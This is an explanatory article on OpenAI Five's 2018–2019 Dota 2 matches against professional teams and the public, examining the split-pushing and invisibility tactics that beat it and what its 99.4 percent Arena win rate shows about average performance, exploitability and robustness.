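# Strategies that beat OpenAI Five in public Dota 2 play, and what its 99.4 percent win rate shows

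## Dota 2, OpenAI Five and the question of robustness

OpenAI Five was a system of five copies of one neural network that played the team video game Dota 2. The AI company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019. That April it beat the world champions, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it was the first AI to do so in an esports game. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. A few teams still beat it repeatedly by avoiding fights, splitting up across the map and using invisibility.

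Whether OpenAI Five's 99.4 percent win rate shows that it is robust depends on what "robust" means. It also depends on some rules of Dota 2, because the tactics that beat OpenAI Five look like cowardice to a reader who doesn't know them.

### How a game of Dota 2 works

Dota 2, released by Valve in 2013, is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character with unique abilities. The teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Kills, money and territory help, but none decides the result. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes.

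Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Waves of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march down each lane toward the enemy base and attack any enemies they meet. Towers guard the lanes and shoot at intruders. Each side has eleven towers, according to Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*, with three along each lane and two in front of the Ancient. Attackers have to destroy a lane's towers in order, since each is invulnerable until the one before it falls, and the Ancient is invulnerable until the two towers in front of it are gone. The barracks stand just behind the last tower in each lane. A team can win without attacking them, but destroying a lane's barracks gives the team stronger creeps in that lane.

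Heroes start weak. They earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and they spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A courier, a small unit that cannot fight, carries the items from the shop to the hero. A hero who dies has to wait before returning at base, unless the player pays gold to come back at once (a "buyback"). Fights matter so much in ordinary play because the winning side can take towers while few defenders are alive.

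Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and fog covers the rest. Players extend their view by planting wards, which are small stationary lookouts. Some abilities and items make a hero invisible, so that even enemies beside it cannot see or target it. Towers reveal invisible enemies at close range. Elsewhere, a team has to buy sentry wards, which reveal invisible enemies in a patch of ground, dust, which exposes those around the user, or a gem, which continuously exposes those around its carrier. Without these items, a team can do little against an invisible opponent.

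Roshan is a powerful monster that belongs to neither side, and killing it yields an item that revives its carrier on the spot. The news site Inverse likened the effect to briefly having a sixth player. Before play begins, the teams take turns choosing heroes in the draft, and no hero can be chosen twice. Strong teams treat the draft as half the strategy, since some line-ups fight well together and others are better at running away.

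### Taking buildings without winning fights

A rule called backdoor protection discourages heroes from slipping past the front to attack the enemy base alone. When the attackers have no creeps near a building, the building takes much less damage and heals as enemies hit it. According to Dota 2 Wiki, in a 2024 version of the game the protection ends once an enemy lane creep comes close enough and returns about fifteen seconds after the creeps are gone. The outermost towers do not have this protection.

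The rule is a deterrent, but two determined players can sometimes overcome it. Kotaku Australia reported that at ESL One Birmingham, two members of Fnatic teleported into the base of their opponents, Evil Geniuses, while their three teammates held off an attack. The pair destroyed the Ancient despite the protection. To do so, they needed a particular pairing of heroes, an item that strips armour and a temporary doubling of damage. Kotaku's writer called such an ending rare in the modern game, so in most games a team still needs creeps to make a building vulnerable.

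Creep cutting exploits this. One player goes behind the advancing enemy team and kills its creep waves before they reach the front. The attackers arrive at the tower without creeps, the protection switches on, and they have to stop and either chase that player or retreat. Sportskeeda's *Dota 2 Guide* recommends a fast hero who can clear a wave quickly. It says that the defenders must already have pushed the other two lanes toward the enemy, and that creep cutting doesn't work at the outermost towers.

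Split-pushing is the attacking counterpart. A player waits until the enemy team has gathered in one lane, attacks buildings in another, and leaves before anyone can force a fight. Even a richer enemy has to send heroes back to defend, which leaves it short-handed at the front, as Sportskeeda's *Split Pushing* explains. Players also call this "rat Dota", sometimes disparagingly. *Dealing with Splitpush* (2016), a guide on the Dota website Dotabuff, describes how the constant recalls frustrate even experienced teams into mistakes that lose them the game.

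A team that wins every five-on-five fight can still lose its base. Suppose it marches down the middle lane as a group and its opponents avoid fighting it. One of them cuts off its creeps, so the group stalls in front of a protected tower, while two others each destroy a tower in the side lanes. If the strong team stays, it loses towers faster than it destroys them. If it sends two heroes back, it can no longer fight as five. If all five turn back, the split-pushers disappear into the fog and start again in a different lane.

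A famous case close to this in professional Dota is the August 2013 final of The International, the game's world championship, which went to a fifth and deciding game between Alliance and Na'Vi. PC Gamer's *Inside the Dota 2 International 2013* (2013) describes Na'Vi as having the edge in one team fight after another. Sengupta writes in *TI3* that Alliance fell back on split-pushing and dodging fights because it knew it could not win five against five. When Na'Vi broke into Alliance's base through the middle, most of the defenders were away destroying buildings in the top and bottom lanes. Na'Vi's players tried to teleport home, but Alliance's S4 interrupted three of the teleports. Alliance destroyed two lanes of barracks and, soon afterwards, the Ancient, which won it the title. The team that was better at fighting lost, although it had not won every exchange and S4's interruption was itself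 a small fight.

Good human teams know how to counter split-pushing. Dotabuff's writers advised pressing split-pushing teams early, before their heroes have enough gold to be a threat. Later in the game, they recommended keeping a hero within reach of each lane and pushing out the side lanes before attacking the enemy base. They also suggested ambushing a lone split-pusher with as few heroes as the kill requires, because a whole team disappearing from view gives the plan away. To follow this advice, a team has to notice what its opponents are doing and drop its own preferred plan in response. By early 2017, after several changes to the game, Dotabuff's *The Death of Splitpush* (2017) had declared split-pushing dead as a plan for a whole game, though its individual moves stayed in use. The avoidance and splitting that later worked against OpenAI Five therefore came from a familiar human strategy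 that had already gone out of fashion.

### OpenAI Five and the game it played

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), written by the system's developers, describes OpenAI Five as built around a single neural network with about 159 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI ran five identical copies of the network, one for each hero on the team. Each copy received nearly the same information, plus an input identifying the hero it controlled. Researchers call what such a network learns a "policy", a rule for choosing an action based on everything the system has observed so far. OpenAI Five applied its policy 7.5 times a second, each time reading some 16,000 values and choosing among thousands of possible actions.

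OpenAI Five received its observations as data instead of reading them from a screen. The early version described by OpenAI (2018) used Valve's programming interface for computer-controlled players, and Valve helped to add a faster way of collecting the same kind of data for the final version. Fog hid the same things from OpenAI Five as it would from a human team. But the network received everything visible anywhere on the map at every step, while a human has to click around to find it. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this difference significantly biased comparisons with people. If it did matter, it should have helped OpenAI Five against scattered opponents, since a busy human can easily overlook a lone enemy who appears in a far lane.

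OpenAI Five's reactions were fast, but not far beyond human speed. It responded to a new event after 217 milliseconds on average, while a typical human takes roughly 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and probably longer during a Dota game.

The network learned by self-play, starting with random behaviour and improving by playing against current and past copies of itself. OpenAI reported that in June 2018 it was playing 180 years' worth of games every day. It did not learn from human games, except that OpenAI randomly varied the heroes' purchases during training and based some of the variations on what people usually buy. OpenAI Five could therefore practise against split-pushing only to the extent that some version of OpenAI Five used it.

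OpenAI Five also played a smaller game than professionals do, supporting only 17 of the 117 heroes Dota 2 had at the time. Those 17 heroes allowed 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, compared with more than 22 quadrillion for the full roster. The smaller number let OpenAI compute the network's estimate of its winning chances for every pairing, and a separate program used the results to draft heroes. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes ran about 20 percent slower, but they measured only the early stage of training and acknowledged that the slowdown might grow later.

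OpenAI also removed the items and the power-up that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the engineering work. In Dotabuff's guide, a split-pushing hero carries one of these items, the Necronomicon. The public therefore had to beat OpenAI Five without some of the tools that suited split-pushing, the approach that worked best. It is hard to say how much this made the system look stronger than it was. A wider game would have given its opponents more unexpected strategies to try, but it would also have given the system more to learn from in training.

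Hand-written rules, not the learned policy, set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, chose which items a hero kept ready for use, and controlled the courier. In games against people, each hero followed a fixed shopping list, apart from a simple routine for restocking consumables such as healing items. Human players buy different items when the other side picks an invisible hero, but OpenAI Five's policy could not change its list. Wards and Roshan were missing only from the early version, and OpenAI had added both by the final matches.

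### Average-case performance, exploitability and robustness

The children's game of rock-paper-scissors is enough to separate three things that people tend to run together when they call a player good.

Suppose that of a hundred rock-paper-scissors players, sixty always play scissors, twenty always play rock and twenty always play paper. A player who always plays rock and meets each of them once wins sixty games, draws twenty and loses twenty. A player who picks among the three moves at random can expect to win, draw and lose about a third of the games each. The rock player has much better average-case performance, which is how often a player wins against the mix of opponents it happens to meet.

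An opponent who studies both players can then beat the rock player every game by choosing paper, but can do no better than break even against the random player in the long run. Exploitability is how much a player can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. By this measure the rock player, who is as exploitable as anyone can be, now ranks below the random player, who is not exploitable at all. The sixty wins didn't reveal this because they came from the crowd's tendency to play scissors.

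If word got around and everyone switched to paper, the rock player would go from sixty wins to none without playing any differently. A game-playing system with a frozen policy, meaning one that has stopped learning, is in the same position. Its opponents can share what they learn between games while it stays the same, so its average win rate describes only how it did against a particular group of players at a particular time.

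The best reply to a given policy can be harder to find or play in Dota 2 than in rock-paper-scissors, where anyone can work out that paper beats rock. It may be something that no human has thought of or could physically carry out. Nobody can test a system against every possible opponent, so its losses in actual play give only a lower bound on how exploitable it is. If it hasn't lost, it may have no weakness, or nobody may have looked for long enough.

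Robustness is a looser idea, and the one people usually care about. It means continuing to perform well against unfamiliar or deliberately hostile play, which requires more than beating a random stranger but less than being unbeatable by any conceivable opponent. It also comes in degrees, and a claim about it is vague unless it specifies who the hostile players are and how much time they have. A system might hold up against one clever team for an evening but start losing after thousands of people spend a weekend sharing recordings of what worked.

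Berner and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that beating the world champions once did not prove a broad grasp of what human players could come up with. They opened the system to the public to learn whether it "could be consistently exploited by creative or out-of-distribution play". Out-of-distribution play is play unlike anything the system met in training. Their question was about exploitability and robustness, while the best-known result, 99.4 percent, is the share of games won against whoever turned up. This raises the question of whether the public results measured exploitability, robustness or average performance.

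## The matches against professional teams, 2018 and 2019

OpenAI tested OpenAI Five against strong teams for most of a year before opening it to the public. The system lost four games in a row to professionals in August 2018, then won twelve in a row. Berner and colleagues list the major matches with their results, lengths and rules. The record below omits four easy wins over OpenAI staff and audience members in June 2018.

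| Date | Opponent | Results for OpenAI Five | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and ex-professionals (the Benchmark) | Won 21:38, won 24:56, lost 35:47 | Several couriers; two games with a draft, one with heroes picked by the audience |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Won 17:00, lost 48:46, lost 38:55 | Several couriers; draft |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost 52:29 | One courier; pre-set line-ups |
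| 23 August 2018 | Chinese all-star team | Lost 45:44 | One courier; pre-set line-ups |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 48:57, won 48:16, won 31:33 | Two games with the line-ups from 22–23 August, one with a draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Won 24:29, won 25:08, won 27:36, won 25:30 | One game with the August line-ups, one with a draft, two with the same heroes on both sides |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Won 17:11, won 31:33, won 28:16 | Two games with a draft, one "reverse drafted" |
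| 13 April 2019 | OG | Won 38:18, won 20:51 | Draft |

The list omits losses to several non-professional teams in August 2018. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, tweeted on 21 August that OpenAI Five had lost those games the week before. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) reproduces the tweet.

### The Benchmark and Team Secret

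The Benchmark was a public match in San Francisco against five players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) put them in the top 0.05 percent of Dota players. After the first draft, the network's estimated chance of winning was 95 percent, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. OpenAI Five won the first game in under 22 minutes and the second in under 25.

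For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked bad ones. The network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9 percent before the start and rose as high as 17 percent during the game, but the humans won. This loss is weak evidence of a flaw in how OpenAI Five played, since a line-up that bad would have handicapped a human team too. It does suggest that the draft contributed a good deal to the two earlier wins.

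Those two wins are more informative about OpenAI Five's weaknesses. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018) describes a human in the second game using Fissure, an ability that blocks a strip of ground, to cut off one of OpenAI Five's heroes. The hero stood there instead of trying to get away. The humans also left several fights by turning invisible and met little resistance, and OpenAI Five often placed its wards where they were useless. Its trouble with invisibility was therefore public eight months before the Arena. Even so, OpenAI Five had more than twice the humans' kills after twenty minutes.

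The players disagreed about how the bots would do against current professionals. Fogged said the bots would win. His teammate MoonMeander expected the professionals to lose a few games and then find drafts and strategies that would bring them to roughly even odds.

Something like MoonMeander's forecast came true four days later, and faster than he had suggested. OpenAI arranged a private best-of-three against Team Secret, then the fourth-ranked team on the professional circuit. Secret surrendered the first game after 17 minutes and won the next two. Brockman tweeted that OpenAI Five won the first game while Secret was adjusting to its style, and was then "crushed". The rules did not change between the games. This was only one series, and the drafts may have favoured one side more in some games than in others, but it is the only case in the list of a professional team losing to OpenAI Five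 and then beating it.

### How the humans won at The International

Two weeks later OpenAI Five played on the main stage of The International in Vancouver. Its first opponent was paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team that had already been eliminated from the tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) ranked paiN among the top 18 teams in the world. The second opponent, which some reports call Big God, was a group of Chinese stars assembled for the occasion, three of whom had once been teammates. Its players had won an average of about $1 million each in their careers, compared with $350,000 for paiN's.

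At the start of the paiN game, three of OpenAI Five's heroes walked in circles while the humans explored the map. The Register reported that about a third of the way in, OpenAI Five began to win fights and collect more gold. paiN responded by taking towers. OpenAI Five stayed ahead on kills but gradually lost its towers, and when paiN won a decisive fight, nothing was left to protect OpenAI Five's Ancient.

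The second game went similarly. *Game over, machines* (The Register, 2018) reports that OpenAI Five started more aggressively than the day before and led by nine kills to four, while the Chinese players spent the early game collecting gold. By the 23rd minute the sides were about level. From then on the humans' gold lead grew until they were winning the fights as well, and they destroyed all of OpenAI Five's towers before winning the game.

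PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) reported that OpenAI Five typically kept pace on kills in both games but rarely matched the humans' income. A team can trade kills evenly and still fall behind in gold because players also earn it from neutral monsters and buildings, and killing a poor hero pays less than killing a rich one. PC Gamer judged OpenAI Five excellent in team fights but weak at moving around the map to complete objectives. OpenAI similarly wrote that in the paiN game the system succumbed to "various high-level strategic pushes by human players".

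OpenAI Five lost time and buildings in both games by pursuing the monster Roshan. Against paiN, its heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair while the rest of the map was open. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who quoted the researcher Mike Cook's running commentary on that game, noted that OpenAI Five had gone for Roshan twice, "even sacrificing part of their base". The next day it lost two towers while fighting Roshan. The reward for killing Roshan is valuable enough that human teams also give up towers for it when the timing is right. Peng (2018), in *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, thought OpenAI Five pursued Roshan well beyond what that reward justified, and attributed this to a training trick meant to teach the heroes to attack Roshan at all.

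An anonymous viewer of the second game, commenting in gwern's discussion of it, described OpenAI Five winning a fight but failing to use the advantage. Around the fortieth minute, OpenAI Five killed four of the five humans while all its own heroes were alive. A human team would normally attack the barracks together then, but two of OpenAI Five's heroes chased the lone survivor through the top lane, leaving three to attack the barracks. The two caught the survivor, but the humans paid to bring their heroes back and fought under their own tower against a short-handed, partly wounded team. The humans won the game about five minutes later. This is one hostile viewer's reading of one fight, though it fits what the reporters saw.

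According to PC Gamer, both human teams also took time during the games to trap OpenAI Five's heroes in situations the heroes could not escape, as the Fissure had done at the Benchmark. PC Gamer presents this as teasing, not as the way the humans won, but it means that two teams, each playing OpenAI Five for the first time on that stage, found a blind spot within an hour and could trigger it on purpose.

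Viewers also noticed stranger errors. Cook saw one hero spend a disabling spell on a single small monster, and another cast its most important spell with no enemies nearby. He thought the bots were bad at big decisions but "surgical" in small ones. Brockman warned against reading much into such moments. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, he recalled a semi-professional who tested OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot, kept beating it, and attributed its losses to its odd habits. A week later the bot still had those habits, but the tester lost to it and never won again. Brockman concluded that the habits had not mattered, since training would otherwise have removed them.

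The anecdote is a fair warning about misplaced spells, but it applies less well to the lost towers, because those decided the games. Brockman's reasoning also assumes that training penalizes every habit a human could exploit, but self-play only penalizes habits that some copy of the system has learned to exploit.

WIN.gg, an esports news site, and Peng both listed poor item choices among OpenAI Five's faults. OpenAI Five bought those items according to hand-written rules, so this criticism does not apply to the learned policy.

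### Why OpenAI Five lost in August

OpenAI made several major changes in the week before The International. On 17 August it moved the system to a new version of Dota 2 with new items and abilities. Berner and colleagues date two more changes to 18 August, four days before the first game. OpenAI replaced the five invulnerable couriers with a single one that opponents could kill, and it removed some "cheating" observations, presumably information that a human player could not have seen.

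The courier change could have hurt OpenAI Five because, when every hero had a courier, each could receive healing items constantly and keep attacking without going home to recover. OpenAI attributed the system's high-pressure style to the extra couriers and expected the new rule to weaken it for a while. Peng reported that the change did degrade performance, and quoted the OpenAI researcher Susan Zhang as saying that there was too little time to train. After the second defeat, however, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the courier change was responsible for the losses, and blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining hand-written rules.

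Team Secret's two wins support OpenAI here. They came while OpenAI Five still had all its couriers, so a top team could win without the new rule. But the rule may still have weakened the system. That would explain why paiN, which ranked below Secret, won at the first attempt, whereas Secret had needed a game to adjust. Another possible explanation is that paiN's players could have watched the Benchmark, which drew 100,000 simultaneous viewers online.

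The draft may also help explain the losses. At The International a third party supplied the line-ups, so OpenAI Five lost a drafting advantage that its network had estimated to be large at the Benchmark. When The Outline asked Brockman what had gone differently, he named the quality of the opposition first, then the draft and the courier. OpenAI had put its chance of winning at 30 to 40 percent. If that was its chance in each game, it would lose both games 36 to 49 percent of the time, so the result was not surprising.

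OpenAI's engineers also adjusted the training by hand. In the final days before the event, they repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, hoping that a risky setting would bring a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues later printed the jagged graph of these changes in a section titled "Bloopers" and concluded that people under time pressure are bad at this. They did not measure whether the changes helped or hurt. OpenAI's Filip Wolski told The Register that on the night after the paiN game, the team lowered the rewards for intermediate achievements such as kills and gold so that the system would concentrate more on winning. The Chinese team therefore faced a slightly different version of the system than paiN had, although one night is very little training.

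The new game version looks like the weakest of these explanations. OpenAI made a comparable switch, again with new items and abilities, eight days before its system beat the world champions in April 2019. That system had far more training, though, which might have helped it cope with the change.

The games against Team Lithium on 5 October 2018 come closest to a controlled test. Two of them used the pre-set line-ups from The International, the same version of the game and the single courier. OpenAI Five won both, so none of those conditions made it impossible for the system to beat professionals. By then it had trained for six more weeks. OpenAI had also doubled the size of the network's memory layer three days after the second loss, which more than tripled the total number of parameters. The opponent was different too, and no one can say how much each of these changes contributed to the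 result. Most likely, OpenAI Five was not yet good enough in August to beat top teams reliably, and the last-minute changes made it somewhat worse.

The main disagreement at the time was over whether more training would cure the underlying weakness. Brockman argued that the losses showed the system's progress so far and not its limit, because its learning curves had not levelled off. gwern saw patchy understanding and "inexplicable blindspots", which he thought typical of systems trained purely by self-play. He agreed that more training would fix some of these weaknesses but wondered whether fixing them would create new ones elsewhere.

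### Twelve wins in a row

OpenAI then trained the same system for another seven months. By OpenAI's account, the version that played in April 2019 had used eight times as much training compute as the one that lost in Vancouver, and had played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from about 10,000. The April version won 99.9 percent of games against the August version. OpenAI noted that this comparison favored the newer version, because both played on a version of the game that only the newer one had trained on. The August version was also an earlier stage of the same system, so it was unlikely to try anything the newer one had not already faced.

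OpenAI Five's results against people also clearly improved. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who blogged about the project, reports that when OpenAI revealed its private matches against Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance in April 2019, it announced each as a 2–0 win. The full list has ten games against those teams, and OpenAI Five won them all.

In three of the ten private games, both teams played with the line-ups from The International, and in two more both teams had the same heroes. OpenAI Five won all five of these games, so the draft cannot account for its winning run.

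The lengths of the games are suggestive too. All five of its losses in August 2018 had lasted more than 35 minutes, while its three wins that month had all come in under 25. Berner and colleagues describe the same pattern in the early style of play. The system went for big fights, won quickly if it got ahead, and had no way back if the enemy avoided fights early on, so that its defeats were long and slow. The two 48-minute wins over Lithium are the best evidence that OpenAI Five had grown out of this. After them, only the first game against OG went past 35 minutes. (The list gives exactly 31:33 for three different games, so there may be a copying error in it somewhere.)

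Short wins do not show whether OpenAI Five had overcome its old weakness in long games or now won before its opponents could prolong the game. gwern raised this question after the OG match. He did not see OpenAI Five fall behind in either game, and he thought its early play might have become too strong for OG to try the stalling that had worked in Vancouver.

### The OG match and N0tail's prediction

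OG had won The International in August 2018, but by April 2019 it was no longer the strongest team, and one ranking that Irpan consulted had it eleventh. Irpan thought this mattered little, because a system that had already beaten several professional teams would probably catch up with the best of them with more training. Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, his speech before the match, called OG "simply on another level relative to other teams we've played". Wolski said the restrictions were nearly identical to those at The International.

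The first game was close for a while. OpenAI Five lost three heroes in quick succession around the fifth minute, and its estimate of its chance of winning dropped. After 18 minutes OG led 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). At about that point OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered in the middle lane and marched on the base, estimating its chance of winning at 95 percent. OG held out for another twenty minutes. In the one-sided second game, OpenAI Five was taking barracks by the 17th minute, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reported, and won before the 21st.

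JerAx, who played for the world champions OG, discussed their defeat in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*. He found OpenAI Five strongest between the fifth and fifteenth minutes and thought a team that was still even at twenty minutes had a very good chance. When OpenAI Five advanced with all five heroes, he said, it was a mistake even to consider fighting, because it had correctly predicted that it would win. Against a human team in that position, OG would have split up and taken the rest of the map, the approach that later beat OpenAI Five in public play. He said they had not done this against OpenAI Five. OG's players had sometimes been too confident of winning the fight, and they had also second-guessed themselves, assuming that OpenAI Five must be attacking for a reason they had missed.

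Several things may have kept OG from playing its best. It was in the middle of its tournament season, and Ramadani wrote in *OpenAI next TI champions?* that the players looked as if they were having fun. Commenters in gwern's discussion of the match pointed out that professionals had little to gain from studying a 17-hero version of Dota with no prize money attached, and that the pool lacked the mobile heroes who suit split-pushing. OG's draft may reflect its unfamiliarity with this version. By the network's estimate, OG's first pick of the series raised OpenAI Five's chances of winning from 52.8 to 65.1 percent. These circumstances do not make the win a fluke, and OG's players did not describe it as one.

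Two games are a very small sample, though. A system with only an even chance against OG would win both games one time in four. The twelve-game run is much stronger evidence. If OpenAI Five had the same chance of winning every game, that chance was probably at least 78 percent, because a lower one would produce twelve straight wins less than one time in twenty. That supports OpenAI's claim that the system had reached the top level of play. But the calculation assumes that the games were independent, with fixed odds, and the critics' point was that the odds would shift as people learned.

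After the match, the commentator Purge asked N0tail, OG's captain, whether OG could win at least one of five more games against OpenAI Five. N0tail was sure it could. He said OG would start winning more with ten games and would win "very very reliably" with fifty. Irpan, who quoted the exchange, added that N0tail thought OpenAI Five had exploitable flaws in how it handled map vision. N0tail told The Register that OG had needed to split the bots up and exploit their flaws.

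There was some precedent for the beaten captain's claim. Team Secret had turned a series around after a single game. In 2017, OpenAI let visitors to The International play its one-against-one bot, which had beaten several professionals, and they found all sorts of gimmicks that worked against it. During the paiN game in August 2018, Cook wrote more generally that players who get many attempts "find ways to crack the AI open".

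The matches after August 2018 offer less support for N0tail's view. SG Esports played four games in one day, surrendered each between the 24th and 28th minutes, and showed no sign of catching up. OG did worse in its second game than in its first. These teams faced a much stronger system than Secret had, and there may no longer have been anything a good team could learn in an afternoon.

Four games is also the longest series in the list, and N0tail was talking about fifty games. Brockman had said in 2018 that OpenAI Five usually overtook a team within a week or two of first playing it, but OpenAI was training the system during that time while the team was doing something else. N0tail was describing the reverse, in which people practise against an opponent that stays roughly the same. Nobody had tried that with the 2019 version. Writing the day after the match, Irpan expected that somebody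 in the Arena would find a strange strategy that OpenAI Five could not handle, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

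## The public Arena of April 2019: design and results

OpenAI revealed its plan for the Arena at the OG match. Two days later, it wrote that it wanted to find out "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". The staged matches could provide little evidence on this because no professional team had played the 2019 system more than four times. OpenAI asked partly because it knew that people could beat its earlier one-against-one bot with clever tricks, and it did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five.

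### How the public beat the one-against-one bot

The bot of August 2017 played a simplified one-on-one game in which both players control the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and a player wins by killing the other twice or destroying the first tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat two of the best players in the world, winning all ten games against Arteezy and all six against Sumail, who called it unbeatable.

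Valve then offered 50 costumes for Shadow Fiend to visitors at The International who could beat the bot. The technology site Hypertext reported that all 50 were gone by the end of the night. Dot Esports pointed out that the people who worked out the bot's weaknesses were not professionals.

Visitors played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI sorted the successful tricks into three kinds. Some players got the creeps to chase them as each new wave appeared. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player around the map, and the bot's tower slowly wore down. Others bought Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They used the speed to get an early kill, after which they needed only one more. A few highly rated players killed the bot in the opening moments by landing three to five of Shadow Fiend's blasts in quick succession. OpenAI wrote that this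 last method took a lot of skill. The first two seem to have depended more on knowing the trick.

OpenAI thought it could fix such weaknesses one at a time. After the professional player Pajkatt beat the bot earlier that week by buying an unusual item, OpenAI added the item to the bot's training. But it did not expect such fixes to be enough in the five-a-side game, where it wanted a system that could "handle totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". OpenAI set this demanding standard almost two years before the Arena.

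Irpan had this precedent in mind when he forecast that someone in the Arena would find a winning trick. He acknowledged that the 2017 bot was an older system and might be a poor guide. He also acknowledged that OpenAI Five might simply be too good, as a version of the Go program AlphaGo had been when it won 60 out of 60 games against professionals. But far more than 60 people were about to try to beat OpenAI Five, he argued. He expected every professional team to try, since a team that won consistently would get free publicity and a team that lost could keep quiet about it.

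### Seventy-eight hours of open play

The Arena ran for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April to just before midnight on Sunday. People registered in advance and could play against OpenAI Five in a competitive mode or alongside it in a cooperative one. OpenAI automatically posted the results of all games to a public leaderboard, so teams could not hide their losses in the way Irpan had imagined.

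In research terms, the Arena was an observational study. OpenAI set the conditions and recorded the results, but volunteers chose whether to play, how often and how seriously. They could keep trying for as long as the Arena was open. One person spent nearly 30 hours on it, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

The volunteers also learned from one another. The esports site ONE Esports described Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to finding OpenAI Five's weaknesses, and GamesBeat counted 486,000 viewers of Arena games on the streaming service Twitch. A team playing on Sunday could know a lot about what had worked on Friday. This sharing made the test better because OpenAI wanted to know what a whole community could do to its system, although most experiments try to prevent subjects from sharing information.

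The game was the same 17-hero version that OG had played. Player.One reported that neither side could ban heroes, unlike in ordinary competitive drafts, and judged that the conditions arguably favoured the AI. The small hero pool probably did, but the lack of bans could have helped either side. OpenAI Five could count on its favourite heroes unless its opponents picked them first, and so could a human team that had built its plan around a hero who turns invisible.

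It is less clear whether everyone faced the same opponent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that OpenAI had switched off learning, so that all participants played one version of the system. But OpenAI apparently kept training OpenAI Five while the public was playing it. Berner and colleagues date the end of the training run to 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, and estimate that the run had by then used about 6 percent more computation than it had by the day of the OG match. The estimates are rough, but nine more days of training at the usual pace would account for most of the difference.

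Both accounts can be true, because a saved copy of the network can play on public servers while training continues elsewhere. Berner and colleagues do not say which copy the public played, or whether OpenAI replaced it during the weekend. A replacement would probably have made little difference, because a few days added very little to ten months of training, and a system that trains by self-play would not have learned from its defeats in the Arena. In a tweet that Packt Hub (2019) reproduced, Brockman similarly compared OpenAI Five to an insect, which acts on instinct and cannot quickly learn new skills. The policy was effectively frozen, so a trick that worked once was likely to keep working.

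### Forty-two defeats

No human team won in the first six hours. The first human victory came after 459 games. ONE Esports credits it to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24. The site also mentions allegations of cheating on the human side, without giving details. WIN.gg counted only three winning human teams in the first 1,000 games.

By Sunday night OpenAI Five had played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 teams. If the three early winners each won once, the humans' win rate roughly doubled after the first 1,000 games, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The increase is consistent with people learning, but with so few wins it could also be luck.

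The humans' wins were mostly long, ranging from 26 and a half minutes to an hour and 11 minutes, according to Player.One. It counts 27 of the 42 wins on the Radiant side and 15 on the Dire side. OpenAI Five's network estimated Radiant's chance of winning before the draft at about 53 or 54 percent, and the rest of the imbalance may be chance.

The winners were very good players. GamesBeat reported 115 winners, with an average rating of 6,500 on the matchmaking scale Dota 2 uses to pair players of similar strength. OpenAI had said that month that a rating of 5,000 was around the 95th percentile, so the average winner was well inside the top 5 percent of players. About 63 percent of the winners held the game's highest rank, Immortal.

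Irpan's forecast was therefore half right. As he predicted, somebody found a way to beat OpenAI Five repeatedly. He also predicted that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill, but hardly any of the winning teams were mediocre. It is hard to say how much skill mattered, because none of the reports gives the losing players' ratings for comparison.

Persistence seems to have mattered too. GamesBeat reported that teams with at least one victory won 24 percent of their games. If that figure pools all their games, those 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each, while the other teams averaged just over two. Some of the winners no doubt played more because they had won, but a team that left after two defeats had little time to learn how to beat OpenAI Five.

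In a statement that GamesBeat quoted, Brockman said that the community had catalogued every weakness and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed game bots suffer from. The comparison with 2017 supports him. Visitors to The International that year won 50 prizes in a single night, some of them with tricks that an ordinary player could copy, whereas strong teams needed a whole weekend to win 42 games against OpenAI Five. But he was answering a narrower question than the one OpenAI had announced, because a system without easy exploits can still lose reliably to a team that has mastered a hard one.

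### What the 99.4 percent counts

OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, so Berner and colleagues counted every game that the humans abandoned as a win for it. These made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, or 44 percent. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games. Excluding them lowers its win rate only slightly, from 99.4 to 99.0 percent, but raises its loss rate from one in 173 games to one in 98. GamesBeat mixed the two counts, reporting 4,075 wins and a rate of 99.4 percent.

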